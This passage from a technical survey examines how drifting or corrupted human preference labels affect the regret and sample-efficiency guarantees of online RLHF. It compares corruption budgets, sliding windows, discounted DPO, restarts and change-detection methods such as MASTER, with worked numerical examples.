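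If the learner were given the value ω = 39, it could add ω/n to each upper limit. B's limit would then almost certainly stay above 0.7, and the learner would drop A after at most about 700 tries, for a loss of about 140.

For responses described by d features, simply widening the confidence set is less effective, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Regret is roughly the radius of the confidence set times the sum of the uncertainties over the run. Allowing for corruption ω raises the radius from about √d to √d + ω, and the uncertainties sum to about √(dT). The bound is therefore d√T + ω√(dT), in which the corruption term grows with √T.

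Their solution is to give each observation a weight of

min(1, α/U), with α = √d/ω,

where U is the learner's uncertainty about the chosen option at that time. A false label does the most damage when there is little other evidence, so labels of unfamiliar options count less. With d = 10 and ω = 100, α is about 0.03. A label with an uncertainty of 0.5 then has a weight of 6%, while one with an uncertainty of 0.01 has full weight.

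With these weights, the corruption adds at most αω, or √d, to the radius, about as much as ordinary noise. The weights also make the learner slower to learn about unfamiliar options, which adds about dω to its regret. The bound becomes d√T + dω, which is 11,000 for d = 10, ω = 100 and a million rounds, compared with about 326,000 without the weights.

Shi and colleagues apply the same principle to comparisons. Their algorithm fits a weighted preference model to the labels from all M sources and chooses an optimistic policy. It keeps a weighted sample of past data so that a few observations cannot dominate the confidence set. Its regret is about d√(T/M) + dω, which matches the lower bound's dependence on T, M and ω.

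When the learner must also learn how its actions change the situation, the bound has another term of order √T. More label sources do not reduce this term, because they all judge the same pair of outcomes. The learner has to learn these effects in a conversation, because it cannot predict the user's replies exactly, but not when writing a single response, where each new word is added to the text.

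Related results exist for dueling bandits. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) includes lower bounds of order d√T and dω when the learner chooses both options. For a finite list of options with a Condorcet winner, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives a regret bound that grows more slowly than T if the total corruption does too.

### Choosing a budget in advance

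The weights depend on ω, which a developer can't observe, so Shi and colleagues replace it with a guess. The bound holds with the guess in place of ω as long as the guess is at least as large as the true ω, but the guarantee fails if the guess is smaller. They suggest √(T/M) as a default, since a guess of this size does not change the order of the bound.

A much larger guess protects against more corruption but weakens the guarantee when labels are clean. He et al. prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If a learner's regret without corruption is at most R, corruption of order R/d can make its regret proportional to T. This result assumes an adversary who sees the learner's choice before altering the label. They note that if the adversary has to act first, a known technique achieves regret of d√T + dω without knowledge of ω. Most ordinary preference drift resembles this easier case,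 because raters' opinions don't depend on which response the learner is about to show them.

The default budget is small for RLHF. With one source and a million comparisons, it is 1,000, or an average deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Suppose preferences moved steadily by 0.8 points over Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, which the 2024 Arena data cannot rule out. The average deviation from the initial preferences would be 0.4 points, making ω about 5,600, while the default budget of √T would be about 1,200. The theorem would no longer apply with that default, although a deviation this small would hardly matter to users.

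### Corrupted labels and changed preferences

The deviation budget is a poor measure of a lasting change. If A's chance of beating B falls from 0.7 to 0.3 halfway through a run, preferences have changed only once, but every fixed ideal oracle is wrong by at least 0.2 on average. An oracle fixed at 0.7 or 0.3 is wrong by 0.4 for half the run, and one fixed at 0.5 is wrong by 0.2 throughout. The budget is therefore at least T/5, or 4,000 for the 20,000 comparisons in the opening example. A learner would lose that much by choosing the worse response every time, so the robust bound guarantees nothing.

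The weights of He and colleagues do not solve this problem either, because they depend on how thoroughly raters have tested a comparison, not when. With one feature and ω = 10, A–B verdicts get full weight after about 180 comparisons. The weighted estimate therefore switches to the new preference about 9,900 comparisons after the reversal, almost as late as the pooled estimate.

Isolated errors have the opposite effect, producing many switches but a small budget. Suppose A's chance drops from 0.7 to 0.3 in 1,000 separate rounds and returns to 0.7 immediately each time. The budget is only 400, but there are 2,000 switches, because each drop and each return counts as one. The table compares four patterns over a million comparisons, with K = 2, one label source and all constants set to 1. It uses the smallest ω that any fixed ideal allows.

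| What happens to A's chance of winning | ω | S | Robust bound, √T + ω | Switching bound, √(SKT) | Variation bound, (VK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.7 to 0.3 halfway | 200,000 | 1 | 201,000 | 1,400 | 9,300 |
| Falls to 0.3 in 1,000 isolated rounds | 400 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 63,000 | 117,000 |
| Dips to 0.65 in the last fifth of each working day | 10,000 | 384 | 11,000 | 28,000 | 34,000 |
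| Slides evenly from 0.7 to 0.3 | 100,000 | 999,999 | 101,000 | 1.4 million | 9,300 |

Always choosing the worse response would lose at most about 200,000 in any of these cases. The robust bound limits regret under the ideal oracle, while the other two limit dynamic regret. If the ideal oracle still reflects the old preferences, a learner that switches to B after a lasting reversal incurs regret of 0.2 per round under that oracle but no dynamic regret.

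A learner that reacts quickly to real changes will also react to false ones. *Online Robust and Adaptive Learning from Data Streams* (Fukushima, Nitanda and Yamanishi, 2020) presents an algorithm with two settings that control this trade-off. The step size determines how fast the estimate adapts, and the threshold limits the effect of outliers.

For a change as large as the reversal, the conflict is mild if the learner keeps comparing A with B. A learner that knew the two possible probabilities could confirm a lasting reversal after about 50 verdicts, with a regret of about 10, and an isolated glitch would barely affect its conclusion. At β = 0.1, however, a learner that samples both responses from its own policy would need about 120,000 pairs to get those 50 verdicts.

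### Which measure suits which kind of rater change

The deviation budget suits **errors and short-lived problems**, such as misclicks, spam and a faulty batch of labels that developers later correct. It also suits tiredness if the standard is how raters judge when rested, although a small daily dip in accuracy can still use up a large budget over a long run.

The measures used for dueling bandits suit lasting changes in preferences. The number of switches suits abrupt changes, such as new guidelines, a new labelling company or a replacement AI rater. Total variation suits gradual ones, such as standards that shift as raters gain experience or a pool of raters that changes a little every week.

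For **changes limited to a few topics**, Levy and colleagues divide the options into known groups and count the changes in each group separately. Suppose 10 of 1,000 options change 99 times in a million rounds and the other 990 never change. An ordinary switching bound limits regret to about 316,000, while theirs limits it to about 63,000, because a change in one group does not force the learner to relearn the other. Their learner sees numerical rewards, so the theorem does not cover pairwise preferences.

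**Permanent bias** fits none of these measures. If raters always favour longer responses by five percentage points more than the ideal oracle would, ω is 50,000 over a million comparisons, while S and V are zero. A learner built for switches would learn the raters' preference for longer responses. It could not detect the bias from the verdicts alone, because they look exactly like those of a fixed oracle.

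**Raters whom the model influences** are difficult for the switching approach because results like those of Levy and colleagues assume that the whole sequence of changes is fixed before the first round. The budget of Shi and colleagues allows deviations that respond to the learner's earlier behaviour, but if the influence lasts, ω grows in proportion to T and the robust bound is again vacuous.

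## Which sample-efficiency claims survive drift?

Few of the published rates hold if preferences keep changing, but most of the claims survive in a weaker form for a learner that discards old comparisons. If the learner keeps many comparisons, some are out of date, and if it keeps few, their average is noisy. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes this trade-off as a tension between the need to "remember" and the need to "forget".

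### The best window

The calculation in this subsection is a heuristic that ignores constant factors. Suppose raters compare the same two responses, A and B, in every round, and the probability that they prefer A moves by v per comparison, always in the same direction. The learner estimates this probability from the last w comparisons. Random noise adds an error of about 1/√w. The oldest comparison in the window is out of date by vw, so drift adds an error of up to that size:

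error ≈ 1/√w + vw.

The sum is smallest at w = (1/(2v))^(2/3), where it equals about 1.9 · v^(1/3). Noise accounts for two thirds of this minimum and drift for one third. The table shows the trade-off for v = 0.000001.

| Window w | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 6,300 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
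| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

The best window holds about 6,300 comparisons, and the error stays near 0.019 however many labels the developer buys. With a fixed oracle, a million comparisons would reduce it to 0.001. Under drift, the error would reach 0.001 only if the drift rate v were almost 7,000 times smaller. The minimum error scales with the cube root of v, so halving v lowers it by only about a fifth.

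Drift in a constant direction is the worst case. If each step of size v went up or down at random, the steps would partly cancel, and the drift over a window of w comparisons would be about v√w instead of vw. For v = 0.000001, the best window would be a million comparisons and the error about 0.002. The total variation V is the same in both cases, so measuring drift by V overstates the harm when preferences wander without a trend.

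### From the window to a rate

Over T comparisons with steady drift, v equals V/T, so the error per round is about (V/T)^(1/3). If the loss in a round is proportional to the error, total regret is about

T · (V/T)^(1/3) = T^(2/3) · V^(1/3).

With a KL penalty, the loss is proportional to the squared error, and the total is about

T · (V/T)^(2/3) = T^(1/3) · V^(2/3).

For a million comparisons and V = 1, these rates come to 10,000 and 100. The corresponding rates for a fixed oracle, √T and log T, come to 1,000 and 14.

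Published bounds confirm the first rate. For bandits with K options and numerical rewards, Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and they give an algorithm that matches this up to a factor logarithmic in K. The heuristic also gives the factor K^(1/3), since spreading w comparisons over K options leaves w/K for each. Saha and Gupta obtain the same rate for dueling bandits. For rewards that are linear in d features, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) gives a lower bound of d^(2/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V measures how far the reward weights move. The heuristic gives the same rate if the noise term is d/√w.

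Not knowing V in advance need not worsen the rate. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) achieves the same powers of V and T without it, for choices from a continuous range. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) still compares against this rate.

The second rate matches a forecasting result. Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, study a learner that predicts a drifting signal each round, then sees a noisy version of the signal's current value. Its loss is the prediction's squared error. They prove upper and lower bounds of order T^(1/3) · V^(2/3), up to logarithms, plus a term that is at most of order V when the signal stays within a fixed range, as a probability does.

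However, a plain moving average reaches the second rate only if the drift is spread fairly evenly. Suppose all of V = 1 comes in one jump. A learner with a fixed window of w rounds has a squared error of up to 1 for about w rounds after the jump, and about 1/w in all other rounds. A window of about √T minimizes the total, which is then of order √T, or 1,000 instead of 100. Baby and Wang prove that no learner that weights past observations in a fixed way can do better than √T here. Their algorithm shortens its window when it detects movement. For ordinary loss, the spacing of the drift makes no difference, because one jump of size V and an even slide of the same size both add about Vw to the total.

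A forecaster also sees the signal every round, whatever it predicts, while an RLHF learner gets feedback only on the responses it produces. This difference matters even when the loss is curved. In Baby and Wang's survey of earlier results for strongly convex losses, the best rate is √(TV) if the learner sees noisy gradients and T^(2/3) · V^(1/3) if it sees only noisy loss values. For RLHF with a KL penalty, T^(1/3) · V^(2/3) is therefore the best one could hope for, and nobody appears to have proved it. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) contains a dynamic regret theorem with a KL penalty for web agents in changing environments. With the problem's size fixed and the window well tuned, its regret bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes only if V does too.

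The rate is worse if the learner needs separate comparisons to learn and these add regret. Suppose it spends a share g of its rounds on such comparisons and loses a fixed amount in each. Its average loss is then about g + 1/√(gw) + vw, and the best choice of g and w makes this of order v^(1/4). Over T rounds, the total is of order T^(3/4) · V^(1/4), or about 32,000 in the example. Suk and Agarwal prove a lower bound with the same powers of T and V for Borda regret.

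### The claims one by one

The table applies these results to eight theoretical claims about online RLHF. Where it gives a worse rate, the learner has to discard or discount old comparisons, which the published algorithms for online RLHF don't do.

| Claim | Outcome under drift | Amount of drift |
|---|---|---|
| √T regret | Worse rate, T^(2/3) · V^(1/3) | Unchanged only if V is below about 1/√T |
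| log T regret | Worse rate, at best T^(1/3) · V^(2/3) | Unchanged only if V is below about 1/√T |
| 1/ε² sample complexity | Holds with a larger constant, then fails | Up to ε/3 within one window |
| 1/ε sample complexity | Holds with a larger constant, then fails | Up to about 0.6 · √(βε) within one window |
| Convergence to an ε-Nash policy | Error rises from ε to about ε + V | Useful while V is small |
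| Greedy sampling needs no exploration | Sampling unchanged, but pooled fit fails | Sampling: any amount |
| Online exploration removes the need for data coverage | Fails unless the learner explores again | Drift larger than ε |
| More data always helps | Fails | Beyond (1/(2v))^(2/3) pooled comparisons |

A √T regret bound holds unchanged only if preferences move less over the whole run than the noise that remains at the end. For a million comparisons, the limit is 0.1 percentage points of total movement. If preferences keep moving at a constant speed, the total movement V grows in proportion to T, and so does regret. Regret can still grow as √T if preferences change abruptly a fixed number of times, as in the dueling-bandit rate √(SKT), where S is the number of changes and K is the number of options. For gradual drift under the logistic Bradley-Terry model, Lee and Oh's bound grows as T^(3/4),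 faster than the T^(2/3) lower bound for linear rewards.

Regret is no longer logarithmic under drift because the squared error stops shrinking. With v = 0.000001 and a window of about 7,900 comparisons, the squared error levels off near 0.00019. At β = 1, this adds about 190 to the regret over a million rounds, compared with 14 under a fixed oracle. Regret therefore grows linearly, but it averages only about 0.0002 per round because small errors add little regret under the KL penalty.

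The 1/ε² claim holds down to the smallest error that the best window allows. Reaching that error, ε, takes 2.25 times as many comparisons as the fixed-oracle formula requires, and the reward may move by at most ε/3 while the learner collects them. In the earlier example with d = 10, κ = 0.197 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 580,000 comparisons, or 22 weeks at 26,000 a week, with a drift of at most 0.033 over that time. For ε = 0.01, the window would last 43 years and the drift could be at most 0.0033. Xiong and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward, not the language model, so simple rewards such as politeness or sentiment may take far fewer and are easier to learn before they change.

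Sample complexity of order 1/ε is much more robust to drift than 1/ε². Because the loss is quadratic, keeping the shortfall to 0.01 at β = 1 requires an estimate accurate only to about 0.1. With one pair of responses and constants set to 1, this takes 150 comparisons, during which preferences can move by up to 0.058. At a rate of 1/ε², the same target takes 22,500 comparisons, during which preferences can move by only 0.0033.

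The constants in proven theorems offset much of this advantage. Wu and colleagues prove a 1/ε guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset whose responses come from π₀. With a million candidate rewards and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires about 200,000 comparisons at β = 1 and ε = 0.01, which would take eight weeks to collect. At β = 0.5 it requires about 3 million, which would take more than two years.

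The guarantee for an ε-Nash policy weakens gradually as raters' preferences drift. If the total drift is V, no policy's chance of beating another changes by more than V, so an ε-Nash policy is still an (ε + V)-Nash policy afterwards, even if the Nash policy has changed a lot. If V is 0.02, an error of 0.05 grows to at most 0.07.

Self-play has another guarantee that holds for any amount of drift. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) includes a regret bound for self-play in which the preference oracle can differ at every step. Averaged over the run, no fixed policy π can beat the learner's policies more often than about

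1/2 + η/4 + KL(π, π₀)/(ηT),

where η is the step size and T the number of updates. For a KL divergence of 10 and a million updates, the best step size makes the excess over one half about 0.003. But each contest in this average uses the preferences of its own round, so the final policy can still do badly under the final preferences.

Drift affects only one of the two parts of the claim that greedy sampling needs no exploration. Wu and colleagues' sampling method keeps producing evidence about newly preferred responses however preferences change, but their fit to pooled data fails under drift.

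With a window instead of the pooled fit, the speed of learning depends on how often useful comparisons occur. If only a share c of comparisons tests the relevant pair, preferences move by v/c between useful comparisons, so v/c replaces v in the formula for the lowest error. In the A–B example, where the policy favours A, the lowest error at β = 0.1 and v = 0.000001 is 0.024 if π₀ supplies one of the responses and produces A and B equally often, which makes half of all comparisons useful. If π₀ produces B only once in a thousand draws, the lowest error is 0.19. If both responses come from the current policy, about 4 comparisons in 10,000 are useful and the lowest error is 0.26.

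Online exploration is supposed to remove the need for a dataset that already covers good responses. Xiong and colleagues stress that this matters for language models because the KL divergence from the initial model π₀ can exceed 25 during training. At that distance, a typical response from the trained policy is tens of billions of times more likely under that policy than under π₀, so early data contain almost nothing like it. Their exploring policy finds such responses once, but to find new ones after preferences change, the learner needs an uncertainty measure that rises again as data age, and it has to cover every relevant direction again within each window.

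The version of their algorithm that relies on existing data has a different problem. Its guarantee assumes that the old dataset is about as large as the online collection, so that new comparisons do not greatly outnumber old ones. With Llama 2's figures of 1.5 million old and 1.4 million new comparisons, about half of the pooled comparisons reflect the old preferences. If a win probability has moved by 0.05 since the old labels were collected, the pooled estimate is off by about 0.026 for a pair that is equally common in both sets.

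The claim that more data always helps fails for learners that pool all their comparisons, such as those in Chen and colleagues' monograph and in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Under steady drift, the window table gives such a learner's error if w is the total number of comparisons so far. The error falls until about 6,300 comparisons and then rises, reaching five times its minimum at 100,000. More comparisons from the same week still help, because they reduce noise without adding older data.

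### What survives unchanged

A guarantee for a fixed oracle remains useful over any period in which the total drift stays well below ε. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) makes this idea precise for linear rewards by treating each short block of a drifting problem as a fixed problem with a slightly wrong model. The model's error in a block depends on how much the reward weights change during that block.

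Real runs may often be short enough for sample-efficiency claims to survive drift. Zhao and colleagues note that developers have improved large models substantially with only tens of thousands of samples, and have built strong open-source chatbots with fewer than 100,000. At 26,000 comparisons a week, collecting 100,000 takes about four weeks.

Even Meta's longer collection might pass this test. Suppose a win probability moved steadily by 0.8 percentage points over the collection's 1.4 million comparisons, the largest average shift that the 2024 Chatbot Arena data allow. The best window would be about 200,000 comparisons, or two weeks of labels, with an error of 0.003, compared with about 0.009 from pooling everything. A developer aiming for an error of 0.05 could ignore the difference, although individual pairs may have moved much more than the average.

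Static regret bounds also hold under drift for algorithms designed for adversarial preferences, although the fixed benchmark may be weak. In a simulation by Saha and Gupta where preferences wander randomly, static regret can be negative because no single option does well throughout the run.

Changes in human opinion don't affect claims about a frozen rater, such as an AI rater with fixed weights or a finished reward model. Some efficiency claims in this literature concern only the stage of training in which developers optimize against a finished reward model. Xiong and colleagues, for example, discuss rejection sampling, which generates responses from π₀ and keeps a subset that matches the best policy for a given reward. In their example at β = 0.1, which uses no human verdicts, rejection sampling keeps about 0.004% of responses. If the learner instead approaches the same policy through 11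 intermediate steps, it keeps more than 36% at each step.

### Drift per comparison and drift per week

The formulas define drift per comparison, but opinions and guidelines change over calendar time. If preferences move by u per week and raters make n comparisons per week, the drift per comparison is v = u/n. Collecting labels eight times as fast therefore halves the lowest achievable error, even if opinions keep changing at the same weekly rate.

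The next table assumes that a win probability moves by half a percentage point a week. It uses the 930,000 comparisons that Xiong and colleagues' theorem requires for ten features and a target error of 0.1. The last two columns use the window heuristic for a single pair.

| Comparisons per week | Length of run | Drift during the run | Best window | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 36 weeks | 0.18 | 19,000 (5 days) | 0.011 |
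| 100,000 | 9 weeks | 0.05 | 46,000 (3 days) | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5 days | 0.005 | 215,000 (1.5 days) | 0.003 |

At 26,000 comparisons a week, preferences move by almost twice the target error before the run ends. At Meta's pace of about 100,000 a week, they move by half the target error, and at a million a week the drift hardly matters. The total number of labels is the same in each case, so a budget that counts only labels omits the collection rate, which affects how far preferences drift during the run.

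Retraining limits this speed. The theorem requires 36 rounds, so finishing in 6.5 days leaves about four hours per round, including the model update. If each update takes two days, the run lasts at least 72 days no matter how many raters work in parallel, and preferences drift by about 0.05.

Working faster also does not help if raters change their standards because of what they read. Suppose each comparison shifts its rater's preferences by 0.0001. In a pool of 20 raters who share the work equally, each comparison then moves the average by 0.000005, however fast they work. With 200 raters, the shift in the average is a tenth as large, and the lowest error falls from 0.032 to 0.015. Hiring more raters therefore reduces this kind of drift if the new raters' preferences resemble those of the existing pool.

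Even if a developer collects all the labels in a single day, preferences can still change after training ends. A win probability that drifts by half a percentage point a week in one direction would move by 26 percentage points during a year of use.

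## What do discounting, sliding windows and restarts achieve?

A learner can forget old comparisons by giving them less weight as they age (discounting), by using only the most recent ones (a sliding window), or by restarting from scratch at intervals. All three methods have proven dynamic regret bounds in bandit problems with numerical rewards. A discounted version of DPO exists for language models, but its guarantee covers only learning from a fixed dataset. No published theorem appears to bound dynamic regret for online RLHF, iterative DPO or Nash learning from human comparisons.

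### A discounted DPO loss

Son and colleagues call their method non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences with a reward r(x, a, t) that can change over time, and it looks for the policy that suits the current reward. Every comparison needs a time stamp, because its age determines its weight in the loss:

−Σₛ γ^(age of s) · log σ( β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser)) ).

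The age of comparison s is the number of time steps between it and the latest comparisons. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95, a comparison's weight halves about every 13.5 steps.

Suppose a dataset covers 100 steps with equally many comparisons in each, and preferences change after step 80. Only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. Discounting with γ = 0.95 gives the last 20 steps about 65% of the total weight.

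If preferences never change, discounting makes estimates less accurate. At γ = 0.95, a weighted average over the 100 steps is as noisy as a plain average over about 39 of them, so its random error is 1.6 times that of a plain average over all 100.

### The offline regret theorem

The theorem measures the expected reward that the learned policy loses compared with the best KL-regularised policy, both judged by the current reward. It assumes that

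- the policies are log-linear, meaning that a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of d known features, up to a constant for each prompt,
- the features and weights have bounded length,
- the best policy's weights move a total distance of at most V, and the learner knows this limit,
- responses from π₀ vary in every direction of feature space,
- the number of comparisons per time step stays between two positive constants.

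For T time steps, Son and colleagues set γ = 1 − √(V/(dT)). With n comparisons, and without constants and logarithms, the regret is then at most

d · V^(1/2) · n^(−1/4).

Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many needed under the n^(−1/2) rate they cite for offline methods with a fixed reward.

If preferences drift steadily, V grows in proportion to n, so the short formula also grows with n. With the chosen γ, the theorem's full bound has a term of about (dV/n)^(1/4) for random error and one of about d·√(V/n) for drift. If the weights move by v per comparison, the sum is (dv)^(1/4) + d√v, which, unlike the short formula, doesn't depend on n. For d = 10 and v = 0.000001, it is about 0.066.

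The theorem applies to a dataset that has already been collected, so the learner does not choose which comparisons to request. The assumption about π₀ guarantees informative comparisons in every direction. An online learner has to collect these itself, and its policy may have stopped generating the responses that raters now prefer. Son and colleagues say their approach can extend to online training, but leave this to future work.

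### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on artificial data and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs that the trained policy ranks in line with the latest preferences, so guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Simulated drift over 100 steps | Training comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial features, 16 responses | Reward weights rotate between steps 33 and 66 | 2,000 | NS-DPO above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97; DPO lowest |
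| Survey questions on global issues | Opinions move from those of the US to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | 10,000 | NS-DPO above 60%; methods without discounting about 55% |
| UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot responses | A second reward model replaces the first at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 | NS-DPO above 50% even when every label flips |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | A safety score replaces a helpfulness score, suddenly or gradually | 15,000 | NS-DPO more than 10 points above DPO under gradual drift |

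The gap reached 20 points when the reward model switched late and most labels changed. The baselines for the language model were DPO, a related method (IPO), and DPO with the time step added to the prompt, which did not help much. On the artificial data, DPO with a sliding window eventually did about as well as NS-DPO but was more sensitive to its setting. Its best window was 33 steps, which kept only comparisons from after the change.

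These drifts were much larger than any in the evidence on human raters. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the two reward models disagreed on 50% to 100% of training pairs, and Son and colleagues report that when the share was 70% or less, NS-DPO only matched DPO. It also matched DPO when preferences did not change at all. In the harmlessness experiment, they calculated γ from the time of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. Their formula gives γ = 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81.

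If only some people change their minds, discounting all old comparisons wastes good data from everyone else. *PEARL* (2026) presents a selective forgetting method for this case. In one simulation, 75% of users' rewards reversed over three training epochs and then stayed fixed. By epoch 10, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than a greedy baseline's.

### Windows and restarts in linear bandits

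In a linear bandit, the learner picks one option in each round and sees a noisy reward, whose average is a weighted sum of the option's d features. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, handle drifting weights with periodic restarts:

1. Divide the run into blocks of H rounds.
2. Within a block, fit the weights to that block's rewards by least squares.
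3. Choose the option with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. At the end of the block, delete everything and begin again.

The best block length for restarts is d^(1/4) · √(T/V), where V is the total distance the weights move. For d = 10, V = 1 and a million rounds, this is about 1,800 rounds, or half a day at 26,000 comparisons a week. Restarts need little memory, while a sliding window must store its observations to remove them later. Setting up either method requires knowing V. If V is unknown, a second learner can try several block lengths and favour those that earn more reward, but this adds to the regret.

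Discounting is also slow to discard old evidence about heavily tested features. Suppose raters have tested a feature 100,000 times, and each test loses 5% of its weight per week. Without new tests, the uncertainty takes about 135 weeks to climb back to 0.1. A restart discards all the old tests at once, and a sliding window discards each test when it leaves the window.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses five-second windows to train agents on people's real-time scores. It assumes that a person's standards stay roughly constant within a window and compares only the ten scores in that window, which gives up to 45 pairs. It treats differences below 5% of the scoring range as ties. Comparing scores only within a window removes the effect of shifts in how generously a person scores, but pairs from different windows still conflict if the person's ranking of behaviours changes.

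Rewards that follow a logistic curve are closer to those in RLHF. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) improves the bound for discounted methods on such problems from order V^(1/5) · T^(4/5) to V^(1/4) · T^(3/4). For V = 1 and a million rounds, this lowers the rate from about 63,000 to 32,000, before factors for d and κ. Lee and Oh match the new rate with an update that stores no past observations. Their learner adjusts its previous estimate using only the newest reward, and keeps a discounted d × d matrix to track how much information it has about each direction.

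### The error behind several T^(2/3) bounds

Early papers on drifting linear bandits claimed regret of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which would match the lower bound. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that a lemma in the first sliding-window analysis was wrong. Later work on discounted and randomised methods had repeated the error, as had an early version of their own paper. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) identified the same error.

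Contrary to the lemma, drift within a window can shift the estimated weights by more than the drift itself. Suppose the old observations are of an option with features (1, 0), the new ones are of an option with features (1, 0.1), and the true first weight falls by 0.01 between the two periods. The fit still takes the first weight from the old data, so its estimate is 0.01 too high. To match the new rewards, it has to make the second weight 0.1 too low, an error ten times the drift.

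The corrected lemma multiplies the drift by about √(dw) for a window of w rounds. With this factor, the bound for the same algorithms becomes d^(7/8) · V^(1/4) · T^(3/4). For d = 10, V = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 237,000, compared with 46,000 for the lower bound's rate. The correction shows that the old proofs fail, but it doesn't show that the algorithms' regret is actually this large.

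Other methods have since recovered the better rate, as the table shows without factors for d and smaller terms.

| Method for linear rewards | Proven rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Window, discount or restart with a standard optimistic learner | V^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | V known |
| Restarts of a learner designed for adversarial rewards | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | V known, same options every round |
| Wei and Luo's black-box method, described below | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | Same options every round |
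| Restarts of a learner that tolerates a slightly wrong model | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | V known |

The last row comes from *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, published in July 2026. Within each block, its algorithm runs several learners, each built for a different amount of model error, and shifts towards those that do best. The options it chooses from may change every round and depend on earlier choices, as responses do in online RLHF. In the example above, the rate is about 78,000. But the theorem requires the path of the weights to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover raters whom the model influences.

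The faulty lemma matters only when options share features. It doesn't affect the earlier results for K separate options, including Saha and Gupta's dueling-bandit bounds.

### A black-box method that detects change

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a method that turns a learner built for fixed rewards into one that tracks changes. MASTER does not require S or V as inputs. It treats the original learner as a black box and runs copies of it for different lengths of time.

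MASTER works in blocks whose lengths double. One copy of the learner covers the whole block, and shorter copies start at random times. In a block of about a million rounds, a copy lasting 1,024 rounds starts at each possible slot with probability 1/32, so about 32 such copies run and take up 3% of the block. The shortest scheduled copy makes the decisions while the others pause. Since a new copy has no old data, it can detect that a rejected option has become good.

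Each copy also reports an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fails:

- **Rewards are too high.** A short copy has earned clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate in the block. Some option must have improved.
- **Rewards are too low.** Average reward since the block began has fallen further below the optimistic estimates than the learner's regret bound allows.

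The resulting regret is on the order of the smaller of √((S + 1)T) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T. In theory, this solves the problem of unknown drift for many kinds of bandit.

The tests are far too insensitive for realistic runs. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, prove that neither test can fail in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. At Meta's pace of 100,000 comparisons a week, so many rounds would take more than 230 years. In a run of a million rounds, the first test requires an excess of at least 15, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. When neither test can fail, MASTER behaves like a method that restarts at random. Its regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. In their simulations with abrupt changes, methods that restart after a standard statistical test for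 change consistently did better than MASTER.

### Does online RLHF meet the black box's conditions?

MASTER's theorem requires four things of the original learner:

1. After each round, it sees a noisy reward whose average is the value of the policy it used.
2. Before each round, it gives an optimistic estimate of the best achievable value.
3. A small amount of drift worsens its estimates and average regret by no more than the size of the drift.
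4. Its bound on average regret after t rounds is no smaller than 1/√t.

Pairwise verdicts violate the first condition if both responses come from the current policy. The first response then wins half the time, even if raters have come to dislike everything the policy writes. Shi and colleagues measure a policy's quality by its share of wins against π₀, and under that measure, drawing the second response from π₀ would solve the problem. Most RLHF objectives use the Bradley-Terry reward instead, so this fix would also require changing the regret analysis.

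The KL penalty is compatible with the first condition. The learner can calculate the penalty from the probabilities that π and π₀ give each response, then subtract it from the verdict. The result has to lie within a fixed range, which requires a limit on how far the policy can move from π₀.

The fourth condition rules out the fast rates that the penalty makes possible. Zhao and colleagues' logarithmic bound gives an average regret of about (log t)/t, far below 1/√t. MASTER could use such a learner only with a weaker bound, so the resulting algorithm would have the slower dynamic rates.

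MASTER's tests also work poorly with a KL penalty because they monitor average reward. At β = 1, an error of 0.1 in a reward difference lowers value by at most about 0.01. Detecting a loss of 0.01 from average verdicts takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, while about 100 direct comparisons of the affected pair can reveal the error of 0.1. A better test would check the fitted preferences directly.

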